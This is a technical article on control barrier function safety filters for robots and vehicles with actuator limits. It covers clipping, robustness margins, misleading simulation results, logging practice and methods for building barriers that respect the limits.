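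To apply the idea to clipping, let d be the difference between the clipped command and the filter's output. The output satisfies a·u ≥ b, so the deficit is at most ‖a‖‖d‖. If ‖a‖ never exceeds A and ‖d‖ never exceeds δ, h cannot fall below −Aδ/γ. In the first system, the filter requires −1 and the actuator delivers −0.5, so δ = 0.5. With A = 1, the result is again x ≤ 2.5. This assumes that the network's proposals stay above −1, as proposals within the actuator limits do.

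This bound can be much looser than one based on the deficit. For example, clipping a proposal of 5 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² at 100 m from the wall leaves no deficit, but the formula still allows a violation of up to 9 m because clipping removed 2.5 m/s².

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) lists saturation, delays and noise as causes of such disturbances, then assumes that the disturbance is bounded. This assumption is often reasonable for noise, because a sensor's specification may limit the error whatever the machine is doing. But the amount of command lost to saturation depends on the state, because the filter requires a larger command as the state gets worse.

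The designer can assume a bound on the missing command if that bound can be established in advance over a region containing the larger set the theorem produces. The argument is circular if the bound depends on the state staying near the safe set, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove. In the second system, the filter outputs 2 − 2x and the actuator delivers −1, so the missing command is 2x − 3. If the designer assumes x ≤ 3, the missing command is at most 3, but the theorem then gives only x ≤ 5, which extends beyond the assumed region. Extending the region to x ≤ 5 raises the bound on the missing command to 7 and the result to x ≤ 9, and each further extension fails in the same way. In the first system, the missing command is 0.5 in any region, so the first attempt succeeds.

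Kolathaya and Ames fix the disturbance bound in advance and require the larger set, which stays invariant under the disturbance, to lie inside the region where the barrier condition holds. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result only for disturbances below a sufficiently small bound. They also show that the original set stays invariant if the disturbance is zero on the boundary and small enough outside. So the guarantee can still hold if clipping starts only after another error has pushed the state out of the original set, provided that the removed part of the command grows slowly enough with distance from that set.

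### Buying robustness with actuator effort

Kolathaya and Ames restore safety in their x² example by adding L_g h, here −x², to the command. For a disturbance of size δ, the state then stays at or below 2 + δ²/4, or 2.25 when δ = 1. But the added command is −4 at x = 2. If the disturbance arises because the actuator delivers too little force, commanding more force may only increase the shortage.

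The filter version adds a margin to the barrier inequality:

L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −γh + ‖L_g h‖²/κ.

A smaller κ means a larger margin. The disturbance can lower h' by at most ‖L_g h‖δ, and the margin offsets all but at most κδ²/4 of this for any value of L_g h. So h stays above −κδ²/(4γ).

Alan and colleagues tested this on a real truck that had to keep its distance from a braking car. The ordinary filter failed consistently because the truck braked later than commanded. The difference between commanded and actual acceleration reached about 4 m/s², and they designed for 4.5 m/s². With κ = 5, the formula guarantees only that h stays above −253 m, which is too weak to be useful on a road, although the lowest measured h was −0.45 m. With κ = 0.8, the guaranteed minimum rose to −40.5 m, but the truck followed 25 m farther behind than intended. With a κ that shrinks as h falls, the guaranteed minimum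 was −4.4 m, the lowest measured h was 0.35 m, and the extra gap was 4.7 m.

These tests support the method for a delay of that kind. The 4.5 m/s² bound is weaker evidence because it came from runs with the ordinary filter. The robust filter issues different commands, and the theory does not rule out a larger difference between commanded and actual acceleration under those commands.

With actuator limits, κ cannot be arbitrarily small. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, note that designers often choose it by trial and error and saturate the command afterwards, which does not guarantee that the margin and the limits are compatible. They prove that an admissible command can satisfy the inequality with the margin if and only if

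κ ≥ ‖a‖²/(M − b),

provided that M > b, where M is again the largest a·u that the actuators can supply. The margin can use only the capacity left over from the ordinary barrier inequality. For the car at 20 m/s, κ can be as small as 0.2 at 100 m from the wall but must be at least 2.2 at 70 m. At 60 m, b exceeds M, so no value of κ works.

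## Why simulated runs can stay safe without the guarantee

A car can stop in time even from a state where no admissible command satisfies the barrier inequality. Consider another car driving at a wall, with gap d and speed v, whose brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s². Its learned controller holds the speed constant and never brakes by itself, so all the braking comes from the filter. The constraint is h = d, and the filter uses a higher-order barrier with gains 1 and 2. The first step gives ψ₁ = h' + h = d − v, and the second requires ψ₁' + 2ψ₁ ≥ 0. If B is the braking, written as a positive number, this becomes

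B ≥ 3v − 2d.

A clip then limits the filter's output to 5 m/s². When v and d are numerically equal, the required braking in m/s² has the same value, which makes three starting states easy to compare.

| Start | Braking required | Braking applied | Distance needed to stop under full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s, 4 m away | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1.6 m | No collision |
| 8 m/s, 8 m away | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 6.4 m | No collision |
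| 12 m/s, 12 m away | 12 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 14.4 m | Collision at 4.9 m/s |

When the car starts 4 m from the wall, the brakes can supply all the braking the inequality requires. The gap, speed and braking all shrink as 4e^(−t), so the car never reaches the wall.

When the car starts 8 m from the wall, the required braking initially exceeds the limit by 3 m/s². Under full braking, v = 8 − 5t and d = 8 − 8t + 2.5t², so the required braking is 8 + t − 5t². It falls to the limit of 5 m/s² after 0.88 seconds, when the car is 2.9 m from the wall and moving at 3.6 m/s. From then on the brakes are strong enough, and s seconds later the gap is 2.19e^(−s) + 0.70e^(−2s). This is always positive, so the car never hits the wall, even though the inequality failed for the first 0.88 seconds.

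From 12 m, the car needs 14.4 m to stop, so a collision is certain whatever the controller does.

Whether a collision is avoidable depends on the stopping distance. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives the condition for a wall and a bounded acceleration as d ≥ v²/(2u_max), which here is d ≥ v²/10. The barrier inequality is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

The filter can also cause a collision that the brakes could have prevented. If v and d start at the same value, full braking stops the car in time for any value up to 10. But the clipped filter eases off the brakes once 3v − 2d drops below 5, which is too early if the starting value is above about 9.33. From 10 m/s and 10 m, constant full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall, but with the clipped filter the car hits the wall at 0.9 m/s.

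The result from 8 m also depends on what the program does when the required braking exceeds what the actuator can supply. Suppose the designer puts the limit inside the QP and has the program use the network's own command whenever the QP has no solution. The network never brakes, so the car hits the wall at 8 m/s. Clipping prevented this collision because, with one actuator, it applies full braking when the required braking exceeds the limit.

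### Easy starts and short episodes

A simulation may never reach the states where the limits matter. If the same car approaches from far away at a constant speed V, the filter first intervenes when d = 1.5V, and the required braking then rises to a peak of V/2. At 10 m/s the peak is 5 m/s², which is the brakes' limit, so clipping never changes a command. A test in which every run starts at 10 m/s and at least 15 m from the wall would show no failures and no deficit, although the same filter fails when the car starts at that speed 10 m from the wall.

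Short episodes can end before a failure becomes visible. In Agrawal and Panagou's system x' = x + u, no controller can keep x below 2 once it is above 1. If x starts at 1.01 and the controller applies full effort throughout, x − 1 grows as 0.01e^t, so x reaches 2 only after 4.6 time units. An episode of four time units would end at x = 1.55 and count as a success.

A gentle nominal controller has a similar effect, and during training the controller may be gentle only because it has not yet learned its task. Kushwaha and Biron observed that after 150,000 training steps, every filter setting they compared appeared safe because their speed-limited walker could not yet move fast. Differences between the settings appeared once it had learned to run.

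A robot can also have a low violation rate because it barely performs its task. With η = 0.7, the walker broke the speed limit on only 6.7 per cent of steps, but the filter overrode the network on 85 per cent of steps and the average reward was about 26, compared with 3,803 without a filter. Kushwaha and Biron call the low rate misleading. The result came from a single training run, in which some episodes were short and cautious and others failed badly.

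### Robots that can stop at once

Some simulated robots stay safe when the command is zero, which makes them weak tests of a filter. If the command is the robot's velocity, x' = u, a zero command keeps the robot where it is. Kim calls a system passively safe if it remains in the safe set without any input, and lists velocity-controlled points and robot arms as examples. For these systems, L_f h is zero or positive, so the zero command satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere in the set, however weak the actuators are. Kim objects to papers that state a theorem for general machines and then test it only on a robot of this kind, because success there does not support the claim about machines with inertia.

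With several actuators, clipping can violate the safety inequality even here. Suppose that at the boundary the inequality is 2u₁ + u₂ ≥ 0, the limits are ±1, and the network outputs (−1, 1). The filter changes this to (−0.6, 1.2), and clipping then gives (−0.6, 1), which violates the inequality because 2u₁ + u₂ = −0.2. Scaling down the whole filtered command until it fits the limits gives (−0.5, 1), which satisfies the inequality. For a velocity-controlled robot with fixed obstacles, scaling down always preserves the inequality because it moves the command towards zero, which is safe.

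*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) trains a wheeled robot to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle in an arena 1.5 m across. The robot drives at 0.2 m/s and the network can turn it at no more than 0.7 rad/s, so its tightest turn at that speed has a radius of about 0.29 m. The filter can also slow the robot down, and in the model a new speed takes effect immediately. As the researchers point out, this lets the robot follow as tight a curve as it needs despite the limit on turning. The limit therefore restricts the filter very little.

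The study's scoring also does not establish that the applied commands satisfied the barrier inequality. The robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for a collision, and the study reports the average reward and how often the robot came close enough to the obstacle to activate the filter. The filter takes over at 0.45 m from the obstacle's centre, and the radii of the robot and the obstacle add up to 0.4 m, so a command that violated the inequality could let the robot move partway into the remaining 5 cm without affecting the score. These measures suit the study's purpose of comparing ways to teach a network with a filter.

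### Generous limits in the 2019 simulations

The simulations by Cheng and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because in one of them the system stayed at the boundary. They trained networks to balance Gym's pendulum while a filter kept its angle within 1 radian of upright. Under the first, untrained policy, the pendulum moved to the edge of the allowed range and the filter held it there. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene. With both learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, the pendulum stayed within the range throughout training when filtered, but left it by a wide margin when unfiltered.

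The motor was much stronger than the standard one. Cheng and colleagues set the torque limits at ±15 N·m, whereas the Farama Foundation gives ±2 N·m as the environment's range. The difference decides whether the constraint can be enforced at all. In the equations of the 2019 paper, the angular acceleration is

θ'' = (3g/2l) sin θ + (3/ml²)u,

with mass m = 1, length l = 1 and, by default, g = 10. Holding the pendulum still at 1 radian takes 5 sin(1), or about 4.2 N·m. A motor with a limit of 15 N·m has more than 10 N·m left to stop a pendulum that is still moving outwards. A motor with a limit of 2 N·m can hold the pendulum only up to 0.41 radians, or about 24 degrees. At 1 radian, even its full torque leaves an outward acceleration of 6.6 rad/s², so no filter could have kept the full range invariant.

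The filter also used a poor model, which assumed a mass and length of 1.4 instead of 1. Under that model, holding the pendulum at 1 radian takes about 8.2 N·m, nearly twice the true value but still well within the limit of 15 N·m.

In the second task, five cars drive in a line and the network controls the acceleration of the fourth. The filter must keep the cars at least 2 m apart. It did so in every trial, while almost every trial without it ended in a collision. The paper's appendix gives an acceleration range of −100 to 100 where it describes the other drivers, but no separate limit for the controlled car. If the units are metres and seconds, the limit is about ten times the acceleration of gravity. A car braking that hard from 30 m/s, the speed the drivers aim for, would stop in 4.5 m. At 10 m/s², which is close to what good tyres achieve on a dry road, it would need 45 m.

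Cheng and colleagues do not report slack values for either task, though these would have been the most direct evidence of whether the limits mattered. If the slack was zero throughout, the first part of their Lemma 1 explains why the runs stayed safe; if it was sometimes positive, they stayed safe without that guarantee, as the car did from 8 m. The published results fit both explanations, though the torque margin makes the first more plausible for the pendulum. The experiments do show that a filter can keep a system safe during learning despite a bad model, which was their main aim, but they provide little evidence about a filter whose actuators are barely strong enough.

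### Where the Koopman filter needed slack

Kushwaha and Biron did report slack, which makes their successes and failures easier to interpret. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which adds nonlinear functions of the state as extra coordinates so that linear equations can approximate the motion. With the margin for model errors written as ρ, the barrier condition is

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) + ρ.

ρ is set to cover 95 per cent of the errors in a separate set of recorded steps. The six tasks below use η = 0.9, and the percentages are averages over three training runs.

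| Task | ρ | Unsafe steps without the filter | Unsafe steps with the filter | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23.0% | 0% | None |
| Cart with a pole, following a path | 0.0009 | 35.0% | 0% | None |
| Quadrotor, hovering | 0.0013 | 0.6% | 0.4% | Near zero |
| Quadrotor, following a path | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | During aggressive manoeuvres |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8% | 37.0% | Frequent |
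| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 1.782 | 97.9% | 82.8% | Frequent |

The two cart tasks come closest to showing that the guarantee kept the runs safe, because the unfiltered policies were often unsafe and the filter met its condition without slack. However, the paper reports minimum barrier values of 1.94 and 1.81, although the cart must stay within 0.2 m of the centre and so can never be more than 0.2 m from the nearer bound. Either the barrier was on another scale or the simulation used a wider bound than the paper states. If the bound was wider, the record of zero violations means less.

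The nominal controller in the hovering task is gentle. Without a filter, the quadrotor was below its minimum height on only 0.6 per cent of steps, and adding a simple penalty to the reward lowered this to 0.3 per cent, slightly less than with the filter. Safe runs on this task are therefore almost no evidence that the filter works. The path-following task is a better test because the unfiltered policy was unsafe on one step in eight.

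Kushwaha and Biron describe the filter as structurally inactive for the two running robots. The linear model poorly predicts the abrupt change in speed when a foot strikes the ground, so ρ is large. They argue that while the robot is below its speed limit, a large ρ may require more than the actuators can deliver, and slack makes up the difference. Once the robot is well above the limit, h is negative enough to make the right-hand side of the condition negative too, and they conclude that every command satisfies it.

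That second reason does not follow from their formula. At the lowest h reported for HalfCheetah, −18.8, the right-hand side is about −0.1, so the condition requires h to rise from −18.8 to about −0.1 in a single step, which is probably impossible. Slack would again have to cover the difference, which fits better with the frequent slack they report. Under either explanation, the filter did not enforce the speed limit.

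The filter may not have contributed to HalfCheetah's lower violation rate. Training also penalised the network for proposing commands that violated the barrier condition, and Kushwaha and Biron attribute a 70 per cent drop in reward to this penalty. A slower robot breaks a speed limit less often, whether or not the filter works. On the walker, a method that used no filter and instead adjusted a penalty during training reduced unsafe steps to 3.3 per cent, compared with 37.0 per cent for the filter.

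### What failure-free runs can prove

A simulation without failures still gives an upper limit on how often failures occur. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A hundred runs without a failure bound the failure probability at about 3 per cent per run, and a thousand bound it at 0.3 per cent. With ten runs, the exact bound is 26 per cent. Kim notes that demonstrations typically use between ten and a hundred trials, and that even a million successes do not prove invariance, because the next run may still fail. By the formula, a million successes give a bound of three in a million per run. That may be good enough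 for some machines, but unlike a theorem, it does not guarantee safety from every state in the set.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned policies, uses the same formula for other confidence levels. Showing with 90 per cent confidence that a policy fails in at most 5 per cent of episodes takes about 45 episodes without a failure, and 95 per cent confidence takes 59. If some episodes fail, the number needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the permitted one. *CORE-RL* suggests adding episodes only while a pass still looks achievable, which saves computing time. But a tester who checks after every episode and stops at the first pass will pass bad policies more often than the stated confidence allows, unless the calculation corrects for the repeated checks.

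The bound applies only to the distribution of starts from which the runs were drawn. If a tester starts the car with v and d numerically equal, at a random value between 2 and 9, the clipped filter avoids the wall every time, and a thousand runs bound the failure rate at 0.3 per cent. If the starts range from 2 to 12 instead, the car reaches the wall from every start above 9.33, and the failure rate is about 27 per cent. No number of extra runs from the first range would have revealed these failures. The bound also applies only to the episode length, nominal controller and actuator limits used in the runs.

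Each state in an episode depends on the one before, so a thousand steps do not count as a thousand independent trials. Kushwaha and Biron evaluated each of three trained networks for ten episodes. If none of the 30 episodes had a violation, the bound for those three networks would be 9.5 per cent. For a new network trained with the same method, the bound would be 63 per cent, because the three networks are the only independent examples.

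### What a simulation should log

The car's runs from 4 m and 8 m look the same in a log that records only collisions. Five further records can show the difference, and most take one line of code each. The figures below are for the run from 8 m, over five seconds in steps of 20 milliseconds.

1. The fraction of steps on which a limit changed the command, for each actuator. Here it is 45 of 250 steps, or 18 per cent. Many clips are harmless, so this number needs the next one beside it.
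2. The largest deficit, together with the time and state at which it occurred. Here it is 3.05 m/s², a tenth of a second after the start. The program must compute it from the command that the machine receives, after every clip and after the actuator model.
3. The slack, as a largest value and as a share of steps. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* warns that slack turns strict safety into a penalty that someone has to tune and monitor.
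4. The number of steps on which the QP had no solution, and the command that the program used instead. With the brake limit inside the QP and no slack, the same 45 steps would appear here if the fallback were full braking. With the network's own command as the fallback, the run would end in a collision after one second.
5. The results from starts near the boundary, reported separately. An average over all starts can hide them.

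A record of solver success is easy to confuse with a record of slack values. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* reports that its program had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a simulated drone race. This shows that the solver worked and that the commands respected the actuator limits. But the filter uses slack, so only the slack values show whether it met its barrier conditions.

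To find starts near the boundary, a tester can sample many states from the constraint set and keep those where h, or a later function in a higher-order chain, is close to zero. States where M − b is small are even more useful, because the actuators have almost no capacity left there. In the braking example, M is 5 and b is 3v − 2d, so when v and d are equal, this rule selects starts where both are about 5 or more. Starts where M − b is negative belong in the test too, because the car can stop safely from some of them but is certain to crash from others.

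The smallest distance to an obstacle is a poor substitute for these records, because a filter that changes commands as little as possible tends to guide the machine along the boundary even when the actuators are far from their limits. In a simulated quadrotor flight from *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026), the minimum clearance with the filter was between 0.000 and 0.001 m. The paper's safety theorem assumes that the QP always has a solution, which a clearance figure cannot confirm.

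Rahmadiansah also varies the acceleration limit and examines when the QP stops having a solution. Repeating a successful run with a lower limit shows how close it came to failing. For the car that starts 8 m from the wall, the clipped filter still stops the car in time with a braking limit of 4.3 m/s², but at 4.25 m/s², 15 per cent below the original limit, the car reaches the wall.

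## Building the limits into the barrier function

A designer can prevent deficits by choosing a barrier function whose condition the actuators can meet at every state in its set. This set, called an inner safe set, excludes every state from which the actuators can no longer prevent a violation. Finding it takes a few lines of algebra for a braking car but heavy computation for most machines. So far, the methods that handle the most states give the weakest guarantees.

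### The stopping distance

Let b_max be the largest deceleration that the brakes can deliver. Under full braking, a car at speed v stops after v/b_max seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/(2b_max). It can therefore avoid the wall only if

v²/(2b_max) ≤ d.

The states from which full braking can stop the car before d falls below 0 form the largest inner safe set for the constraint d ≥ 0. Full braking keeps the car inside this set, and no controller can maintain d ≥ 0 if the car starts outside it. With maximum braking of 2.5 m/s², a car moving at 20 m/s is in the set only if d is at least 80 m.

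The matching barrier is h = d − v²/(2b_max), and its rate of change is h' = −v(1 + u/b_max). Full braking makes this zero at any speed, so it always satisfies the barrier inequality. Solved for the command, the inequality becomes

u ≤ b_max(α(h)/v − 1).

Inside the set, α(h) is never negative, so the filter never requires more braking than b_max. The table compares this barrier with the headway barrier for a car at 20 m/s, using α(h) = 0.5h for both.

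| Distance to the wall | Highest acceleration under the headway barrier | Highest acceleration under the stopping-distance barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 12.2 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 100 m | 6.7 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |
| 90 m | 3.9 m/s² | −1.9 m/s² |
| 80 m | 1.1 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |

At 80 m only immediate full braking can still prevent a collision, yet the headway barrier would let the car accelerate.

The headway rule also has an inner safe set. Under full braking, d − 1.8v keeps falling until the speed drops to 4.5 m/s, so above that speed the car needs d ≥ v²/5 + 4.05 to keep satisfying the rule. At 20 m/s this is 84 m, compared with 36 m under the rule alone.

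*Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* writes the stopping condition as h = √(2b_max d) − v, so the command has the same influence on h' at every speed. The slope of the square root is infinite at d = 0, so the paper adds a small constant that keeps the car slightly away from the wall. It repeats the construction for longer chains, such as a car whose command sets how fast the braking builds up. With one actuator, the paper's tuning algorithm always finds suitable constants in a finite number of steps, even with upper and lower limits on every state in the chain. With several actuators, the paper proves two special cases and leaves the rest as a conjecture.

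### The input-constrained CBF

Most machines have no stopping-distance formula. The input-constrained CBF of Agrawal and Panagou is a general recipe for shrinking a constraint set until the actuators can cope. It starts from b_0 = h and defines

b_{i+1}(x) = inf over u in U of [L_f b_i(x) + L_g b_i(x)u + α_i(b_i(x))],

for i from 0 to N − 1, with functions α_i that the designer chooses. (The b_i are functions of the state and have nothing to do with the b in a·u ≥ b.)

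The infimum selects the most harmful admissible command. If h = 0 and b_1 ≥ 0 at some state, even that command cannot make h fall there, so the system cannot leave the constraint set through that state. A controller that keeps b_1 non-negative therefore keeps h non-negative too. If the actuators cannot keep b_1 non-negative, the designer repeats the step with b_2, and so on. Where the command does not appear in the derivative, the infimum has no effect and the step is the same as for a higher-order barrier.

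Let C_i be the set where b_i ≥ 0, and let C* be the intersection of C_0, C_1, ..., C_N. The last function, b_N, is an input-constrained CBF if there is an α_N such that, at every state of C*,

sup over u in U of [L_f b_N(x) + L_g b_N(x)u] ≥ −α_N(b_N(x)).

This is the ordinary CBF condition, evaluated at the command that best satisfies it, but it has to hold only on C*. The filter is the ordinary QP with b_N in place of h and the input limits included as constraints.

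The proof applies Nagumo's theorem at each point on the boundary of C*, where at least one b_i is zero. If i < N, the state also lies in C_{i+1}, so b_{i+1} ≥ 0 and no admissible command can make b_i fall. If i = N, the filter's inequality prevents b_N from falling. The filter therefore has to enforce only one inequality, although C* may have many sides. If C* never touches the boundary of C_N, every sufficiently regular admissible controller keeps the system in C* without a filter.

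The system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and h = 2 − x, shows how much depends on the choice of α_0. With α_0(h) = kh, the most harmful command is u = 1, and

b_1 = 2k − 1 − (k + 1)x.

| k | C* | Can the actuator keep the state in C*? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 0.5 | Yes, but C* is smaller than necessary |
| 2 | x ≤ 1 | Yes, and C* is the largest inner safe set |
| 5 | x ≤ 1.5 | No, the final condition fails |

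With k = 2 and α_1(b_1) = b_1, the filter allows u ≤ 1 − 2x. At x = 0.9 it allows at most −0.8, whereas the filter based on h = 2 − x allowed 0.2. Under the new filter, x approaches 1 without crossing it. The value k = 5 can also be used, because a further step with α_1(b_1) = 4b_1 again gives x ≤ 1.

In this example a designer can see which constants work. But *Analytical Construction* points out that, in general, it is somewhat unclear when the repeated shrinking produces a set that the actuators can keep invariant.

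*Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (Ames, Notomista and colleagues, 2020) treats the command as part of the state and adds a barrier for its limit, but the filter must then satisfy this barrier and the safety barrier at once. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* combines safety, stability and input limits in one function. This guarantees that the QP has a solution, but the designer must first find such a function.

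### What the value 2.33 proves

For their cruise-control example, whose clipped version left the safe set, Agrawal and Panagou chose N = 2 with α_0(h) = 4h, α_1(h) = 7√h and α_2(h) = 2h. They describe the choice as arbitrary, and the resulting filter is safe in part because it brakes much earlier than it has to. If the gap is closing at 10 m/s and there is no drag, full braking keeps the headway rule when h is at least 6.4 m, but C* requires about 22 m.

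To test the final condition, they minimised

sup over u in U of [b_2'(x, u) + α_2(b_2(x))]

over the states in C*. The barrier is valid if and only if the minimum is at least zero, and their solver returned 2.33.

This is good evidence but not a proof. The minimisation is non-convex, and standard software searches downhill from a starting guess, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. The software returns the value at one state, so the true minimum is at most 2.33, but the theorem needs it to be at least zero. Because the system has only two state variables, the designer could complete the proof by checking the value on a grid of states and bounding how much it can change between grid points.

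The answer also depends on which states the search includes. Without drag, and with w for the closing speed in metres per second, the quantity on the edge of C* where b_2 = 0 is

9.8 + 24.5(20.1 − 4w)/(20.1 + 4w),

which is negative for w above about 11.7. The guarantee therefore holds only if something else, such as the speed limit in the nominal controller, prevents the car from closing faster than that.

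Agrawal and Panagou's other example is a 1,000 kg spacecraft with five states that approaches a rotating space station and has to stay within a 10-degree cone in front of the docking port. Its thrusters can deliver 0.25 kN in total. When the inequality is too strict, the filter can raise the slope of α_2, subject to a penalty. Unlike a slack variable, this cannot loosen the inequality on the boundary, because the slope multiplies b_2, which is zero there. The spacecraft stayed within the cone in a simulated approach from 100 m. This supports the design but does not prove it, because Agrawal and Panagou give no minimum like the 2.33 for this example.

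### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the largest inner safe set directly. It gives each state the value

V(x) = max over admissible controllers of the lowest h along the resulting trajectory.

Some controller can keep h non-negative from x onwards exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. For the car with h = d, the best controller brakes fully, and the lowest h is the distance left when the car stops. This gives V = d − v²/(2b_max), which is the same as the stopping-distance barrier. At 70 m and 20 m/s, V is −10 because the car needs 80 m to stop.

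For other systems a computer finds V on a grid of states. It starts with V = h, the value for a time horizon of zero, and lengthens the horizon T step by step according to the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

∂V/∂T = min{0, max over u in U of ∇V·(f + gu)}.

The inner maximum ranges over the admissible input set. If some admissible command can keep V from falling at a state, V stays the same there. Otherwise, V falls at the slowest rate that any admissible command allows. Once V stops changing, the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest inner safe set, apart from grid error.

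The grid also limits how many state variables the method can handle. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million points and six need 10¹², which take up 8 terabytes at eight bytes a point. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the method is typically limited to six or seven dimensions, and their quadcopter with a pendulum has ten.

### Sum-of-squares synthesis

Sum-of-squares methods replace the grid with algebra. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative, and a computer can search for such a sum with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative wherever h ≥ 0, the program looks for sums of squares s_0 and s_1 with

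p = s_0 + s_1 h.

Take x' = x + u again, now with h = 1 − x². The controller u = −x holds the state still, so h' = 0 and the barrier inequality holds. It remains to prove that this controller respects the limits, which means that 1 − x and 1 + x are non-negative wherever h ≥ 0. The identity

1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²)

settles 1 − x, and replacing x by −x settles 1 + x. Nobody has to check individual states.

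In this example, the input limits enter through a controller that the designer writes down. Many sum-of-squares methods also use an explicit controller, searching for a polynomial one together with the barrier. Requiring a polynomial can be a serious drawback when the best safe controller is not one, such as a controller that switches to full braking. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) avoids this requirement by using conditions that involve only the barrier and the input set. For polynomial dynamics and flat-sided input limits, such as a separate range for each motor's torque, it checks a given barrier with a single convex program. Finding a new barrier takes a sequence of such programs.

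The computation needed for sum-of-squares methods grows with the number of states and the degree of the polynomials. A degree-8 polynomial in two variables gives a matrix with 15 rows. With four variables the matrix has 70 rows, and with ten it has 1,001 rows and about half a million independent entries. For a fixed degree, the matrix grows more slowly than a grid as states are added, but a low-degree polynomial may describe the safe set badly. Agrawal and Panagou say that both reachability and sum-of-squares methods scale poorly. Even so, *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses sum-of-squares methods to enlarge the sets on which backup controllers rely.

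With a solver for general logical formulas, the functions involved need not be polynomial. When the actuator limits form a box, the largest a·u that the actuators can supply has an explicit formula, the M of the earlier feasibility test. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Jun Liu, 2025) uses this formula to replace the condition "at every boundary state, some admissible command makes h rise" with "L_f h + M > 0 at every boundary state", which does not contain u. The solver dReal can prove such statements even when they contain sines and exponentials. It works to a tolerance, so its proofs are reliable but its counterexamples may be false alarms. In a two-state example with commands between −1 and 1, Liu certified a larger region than an earlier sum-of-squares design did, even though Liu's region had to guarantee stability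 as well as safety.

### A barrier made of flat pieces

Samanipour and Poonawala (2026), in *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control*, use a small neural network to turn the search into linear programs, which computers solve quickly. A ReLU is a network unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network of such units divides the state space into cells with flat sides, and within each cell its output is an affine function of the state. The method goes as follows:

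1. Choose a nominal controller, and train a ReLU network to imitate the motion of the machine under that controller.
2. Give the barrier an affine formula in every cell, with matching values where cells meet. With a linear α, the barrier condition is then affine in each cell too, so it holds throughout the cell if it holds at the corners. A linear program finds the coefficients.
3. Repeat this with several slopes for α, and take the largest of the resulting barriers at each state. The new safe set is the union of the individual ones, and a union of invariant sets is invariant.
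4. Return to the true equations. On each flat piece of the boundary, search for the state where the best admissible command does least to raise h. If h still falls there, add an error margin to that cell and solve the linear programs again.

This took 46 seconds for a pendulum with a torque limit of ±1.5, and 1,466 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, which has four states and a force limit of ±30 N. The pendulum is a mild test of actuator limits because its gravity term never exceeds 1, so the motor can hold it still at any angle. Gymnasium's standard pendulum motor can do this only up to 24 degrees.

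The last step, which Samanipour and Poonawala call exact, has the same weakness as the cruise-control check. They search for a minimum on each piece with off-the-shelf nonlinear solvers, which may miss the lowest point when the dynamics are curved. The search also treats each piece separately, but where two pieces meet at an outward edge, a single command must satisfy both conditions. There may be no such command even if each condition can be satisfied on its own. The nominal controller satisfied both conditions on the approximate model, which makes a conflict less likely, but the check does not rule one out.

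### Learning a barrier that respects the limits

A system with ten states is too large for a grid and hard to handle with polynomials. Liu and colleagues represent the barrier function with a neural network and train it to respect the actuator limits. They acknowledge that their approach "abandons formal guarantees" to scale to larger systems.

They begin with the designer's constraint h and subtract a square:

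h* = h − (nn(x) − nn(x_e))²,

where nn is the network and x_e is a state that certainly belongs in the safe set, such as the drone hovering level with the pendulum upright. The square can only lower h, so training can shrink the constraint set but never admit a state that the designer excluded. At x_e the square is zero, so the set never becomes empty. They then build a higher-order barrier from h*.

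Training minimises the saturation risk, which is the rate at which the barrier falls even under the best admissible command. A positive risk at a boundary state means no admissible command can keep the system in the set. The barrier's rate of change is affine in u, so the best command is always at a corner of U. A quadcopter has four rotors, each with a lowest and a highest thrust, so the program only has to compare 16 corners.

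Two procedures then alternate. The critic searches for the boundary states with the highest risk. It starts from 500 states, half of them random and half left over from its previous search, moves each one along the boundary toward higher risk for 20 steps, and keeps the worst. The learner then adjusts the network to lower the risk at those states. It works on many states at once because lowering the risk at one can raise it at another. In a test that used a single state at a time, training never finished.

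The learner could also lower the risk by shrinking the set to almost nothing, so the training objective includes a term that rewards it for moving sampled states into the set. Raising this term's weight from 0 to 200 more than tripled the set's volume. On a small cart-and-pole problem, where the largest possible set could be computed, the learned set reached 95 per cent of that maximum volume.

For the quadcopter, the constraint limits the combined tilt of the drone and the pendulum to 45 degrees. Liu and colleagues compared the learned barrier with a hand-designed formula, whose constants they tuned with the same objective. They also compared it with model predictive control, which plans a short trajectory at every step and accepts it only if it ends in a small set of states already known to be safe.

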